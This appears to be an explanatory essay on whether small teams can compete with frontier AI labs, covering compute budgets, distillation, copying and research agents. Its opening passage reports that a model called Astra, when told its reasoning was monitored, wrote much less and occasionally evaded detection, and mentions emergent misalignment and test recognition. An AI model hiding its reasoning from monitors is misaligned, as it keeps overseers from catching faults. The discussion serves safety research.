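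Detectors are easier to test on small models, because a researcher can plant a fault and know what the detector should find. A detector that misses the fault probably isn't ready for a large model, though one that finds it may still fail on a more capable model. OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and it found in tests that Astra controls that reasoning better than earlier models did. Telling Astra about the monitor sometimes made it write much less, which occasionally let it escape detection.

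### The case for transfer

The strongest reply is that how a model acquired a fault matters more than the model's size. Golechha and colleagues argue that if a small model picks up a fault in roughly the way a future frontier model would, the two should represent it in roughly similar ways, and a remedy for one has a fair chance of working on the other. They also point out that the most dangerous models don't exist yet, so nobody can study them directly. Research on emergent misalignment supports their argument, since the effect has appeared in models from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, from several developers, and after both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When small models didn't show it, the training data was part of the reason, because medical advice produced the effect where code did not.

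This is persuasive for faults that come from how models generalize their training, but less so for recognising a test or hiding reasoning from a monitor. Those depend on abilities that small models mostly lack, and a realistic training history won't supply them. Matching the history is difficult even for emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues followed Anthropic's published method as closely as they could and got inconsistent results. Without access to Anthropic's training, they can't tell whether the cause was the size of their models, their data or some unpublished step.

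Outside testers sometimes get to examine a frontier model before release, but not for long. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could see its reasoning at high volume on only two of them. A team that had already debugged its tests on open-weight models could spend more of that time testing the frontier model.

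## Does a large lab's advantage in computing power outweigh what small teams can do?

Small teams lack both compute and access to frontier models. Companies that build general-purpose models on a fraction of the leaders' budget show the extent to which better methods can compensate for limited compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI asked whether companies with about a tenth of the frontier's compute can keep up. The gap is sometimes wider, as in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined.

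A poorer company can try to use its computing power more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying those of richer labs, or training on the outputs of their models. These approaches narrow the gap with richer labs only if they help the poorer company more. If both sides halve the compute they need for a given result, a tenfold gap between them stays the same.

### Inventing better methods

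A shortage of compute pushes researchers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek invented a way to compress the key-value cache, and also GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and scores several answers to the same question against one another. A smaller company can also try an untested design more easily, because it loses less money on a failed run than a lab with $100 million at stake.

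Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that poorer companies invent faster. Rich labs can test more ideas, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger models. Rich labs also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

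The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of those inventions, including the transformer, took little compute to test. Google's advantage with the transformer may have been its researchers, and a university can sometimes hire equally good ones.

### Why labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs

Before the training run that produces a released model, a lab tests ideas at several sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their research and development (R&D) compute. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

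| Company and period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs but 41 times as much on everything else, so comparing only final runs understates its lead. These figures are rough because Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Spending also overstates the computation used in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between short runs than during one long run.

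OpenAI's budget has grown since. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to all its compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Epoch AI describes this as roughly triple the 2025 total.

If experiments limit progress, a tenfold budget lets a lab test ten times as many ideas of the same size, or the same number of ideas on models about three times as large, since the cost of a training run grows with the square of the model's size. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple model of the trade-off, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

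speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

"Software progress" here means better algorithms and data, and labour includes work by AI. With the same number of equally good researchers, a lab with ten times the compute progresses 10^0.45, or 2.8, times as fast. The lab with less compute would need 6.6 times as much labour to match it. The exponents are assumptions. If compute were the only limit, extra labour would not help. The tenfold gap would make little difference if experiments hardly mattered. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research.

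### Copying what works

A team that follows another doesn't have to repeat its failed experiments, and sometimes it only needs to learn that something is possible. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind. On a standard accuracy measure, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

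Reasoning models spread the same way. Several other developers had their own within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a more speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

Copying a method still takes time, because even a company that learned it on the day a rival released it would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep working in the meantime. Rich labs also copy from poorer ones, most easily when the poorer lab publishes its methods and weights. Moonshot adopted the Muon optimizer from a public contest, and a larger lab could do the same.

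If copying removed most of the need to experiment, followers would spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Much of MiniMax's final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, and without the Hailuo family its share falls to around 12%. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but both followers clearly still spend heavily on exploration.

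Labs can also make copying harder by withholding information. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's research in autumn 2026. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

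### Training on a stronger model's answers

In the original form of distillation, the smaller model (the student) learns from all the probabilities that the larger one (the teacher) computes. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The student's loss at that position is

loss = −(0.7 ln *p*_A + 0.2 ln *p*_B + 0.1 ln *p*_C)

where *p*_A, *p*_B and *p*_C are the student's own probabilities. The loss is lowest when they equal the teacher's, so the student learns how plausible B and C were as well as that A was likeliest.

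A developer who rents the teacher model usually sees only its text. The developer collects questions, has the teacher write out its reasoning and answers, often discards answers that fail a check, and trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token. Over many answers, the teacher writes A 70% of the time, so the student's average loss comes to the same formula. Because individual answers are a noisier signal, the student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

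A university group can afford to distil a large model into a smaller one, because the amount of text needed can be small. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. At the 60 cents per million tokens that a marketplace charged for gpt-oss-120b in 2025, generating that much text with an open-weight teacher model would cost $2,400. At the speed that Khandelwal and colleagues measured for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, four A100s would process it in a little over two days.

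The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1 and four of its students, which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and MATH is an easier set of competition problems.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
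| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a small model loses when it is distilled from a larger one depends heavily on the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. On GPQA Diamond it scored about 34%, where guessing scores 25%. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model is nearly as large as R1 if only active parameters are counted, but R1 has 671 billion in total, 21 times as many, and recalling facts depends on total size.

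These students date from early 2025. In the 2026 phone benchmark, Qwen3.5 9B scored 79% on GPQA Diamond, higher than R1. The best performance a small student can reach therefore rises as starting models and training methods improve, even if it stays below that of the best large model at the time.

Distillation's effect on compute is harder to estimate. On MATH, the distilled students needed several orders of magnitude less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same scores. On GPQA Diamond they needed several times less. Epoch AI distrusts such large savings on single tests and looked for cases where a model kept its abilities across many of them:

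- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on its contribution.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially of factual recall.

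One of these cases saves training text and the other saves parameters, and neither saving translates directly into a saving in compute. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it, and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Reasoning well in many settings also usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a company that distils still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training runs.

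Distillation mainly helps the poorer side, because a company gains far more from the outputs of a better model than from those of a worse one. This makes it different from inventing or copying.

### The dispute over distillation

A lab can keep its strongest model to itself, sell it only to chosen customers, or forbid customers to train rival models on its outputs. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it offered the model to selected organisations first, according to Mink's *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms place restrictions on using their models to build competitors.

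In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said MiniMax extracted the most, over 13 million exchanges. At around 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, that would be 130 billion tokens. This is less than 1% of the text on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, but about 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

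On 8 September, three US security agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web (2026) in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An unnamed US official called it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

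Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Denain and Wu mention a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate fits the smaller claim better, since it allows for both substantial help from distillation and the Chinese companies' own work. The legal question is simpler for a small team that distils from an open-weight model whose licence allows distillation.

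### What a tenfold gap costs in time

Epoch AI's overall view is that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, although a large breakthrough could change that. The growth rates in the meek-models argument give a rough idea of what the gap means in months. If a leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and a follower's grows just as fast from a tenth of the level, the follower arrives 10.5 months later:

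delay = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln 14 years

If distillation shrinks the ratio from 10 to about 3.3, the delay falls to 5.5 months, which is within the range of three to seven months that researchers measured for open-weight models in 2026. The match may be partly coincidence, because the 14-fold rate is an assumption about spending, chips and algorithms, and the compute gap differs between companies. Still, the calculation shows how a company with much less compute than its competitors can trail them in ability by only a few months.

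The delay would grow if the compute gap widened. Epoch AI expects American data-centre construction and US controls on chip exports to make it hard for Chinese companies to narrow the gap in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening.

### What this means for a university group

MiniMax and Z.ai have small budgets only in comparison with OpenAI. In one year, MiniMax's spending on R&D compute was roughly 1,700 times the $85,000 price of a four-A100 machine. OpenAI's was 59,000 times that price in 2024. A university group has to use such a machine for several years. With 1,700 times the compute, MiniMax could run as many experiments as the university group on models about 40 times as large. If MiniMax can't close a tenfold gap, a university group has no realistic chance of building a general frontier model.

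That conclusion doesn't cover narrow tasks. Epoch AI notes that distillation saves much more for anyone who cares about only a few abilities, as the MATH results suggest. Extra compute also helps little once scores on a task are near the maximum. A small team that fine-tunes a model to extract relations from text is competing with a large lab's general model, which the lab usually hasn't tuned for that task.

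Open-weight models also give small teams a free starting point. At the speed of Khandelwal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter run, four A100s would need about a century to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, but anyone can download the finished model. A frontier lab gains little from a model weaker than its own, so free weights help small teams almost exclusively.

But the supply of free models depends on companies that release or withhold them for their own reasons. In April, Epoch AI described Alibaba as keeping its best models closed and Meta as wavering after years of arguing for open release. Releases continued after that, and Amazon and Moonshot both published strong models in the last two months of the year. Even with free weights, a team starts from models that are some months behind the frontier.

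Small teams can also still make breakthroughs, since researchers tested many of the innovations behind today's large models with little compute. But a small team has trouble keeping its advantage, because larger labs can adopt the ideas it publishes. Those labs gain more than the inventor does from a method like the transformer, whose savings grow with scale. Keeping an idea secret would protect the advantage, but universities mostly publish their work.

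### What AI research agents change

An agent that writes code, launches training runs and reads the results gives a team more labour, which seems to favour small teams because they are short of people. Agents can already run hundreds of small experiments without supervision.

Anthropic's experience shows how much a modest budget can buy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes giving Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was

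share of gap recovered = (score reached − weak supervisor's own score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct training answers − weak supervisor's own score)

Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, which many research grants could cover. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as the humans. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the usual weakness of small experiments.

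Large labs use the same tools much more heavily. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, one researcher's usage would match the price of a four-A100 machine in a little under five months. Mink points out that running time is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did, and OpenAI's own costs are surely below its public prices. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

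Labs can also use their models before anyone else. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending rose from about $150 in July to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra about five weeks before the first outside customers. Early access may not always put a lab ahead of outsiders, though. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that outsiders using Anthropic's best public models could get more help with engineering than OpenAI's staff got from their internal ones.

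Merging more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the effect on its research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, the lab's research then speeds up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or 1.8. Kwa thinks 2.5 is a better estimate than 2.8 for the researcher, partly because AI-written code can be wordier or less useful.

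By the same formula, a small team with equally good agents would also speed up its research 1.8-fold, as long as compute doesn't limit it more than the formula assumes. But compute at the leading labs is tripling every year, by Kwa's figure, and that alone would speed up their research by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6. A lab with both the agents and the added compute would speed up about 2.9-fold in a year, while a university with the same agents and unchanged hardware would speed up 1.8-fold and fall further behind.

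Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that the lab has sped up, though the cause is disputed. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews and estimated that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the overall estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

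METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments as its researchers became faster, and that accounting for this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Either explanation favours large labs, because agents and experiments both use compute.

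A third explanation is that Anthropic's jump may be a one-time gain from reasoning training, which OpenAI's models got a year or so earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the rate of progress of OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were still weak. If so, Anthropic's gain came from a method that other developers can copy, and METR's figure is weaker evidence about agents. The public evidence isn't yet enough to choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted so much of what METR saw.

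Falling prices will help small teams in the meantime. Roodman found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year. If that rate also applies to research agents, the work that cost OpenAI's median researcher $600 a day in August 2026 will cost about $46 a day a year later. The labs will have stronger agents by then, but a small team studying its own question needs only agents good enough for that question.
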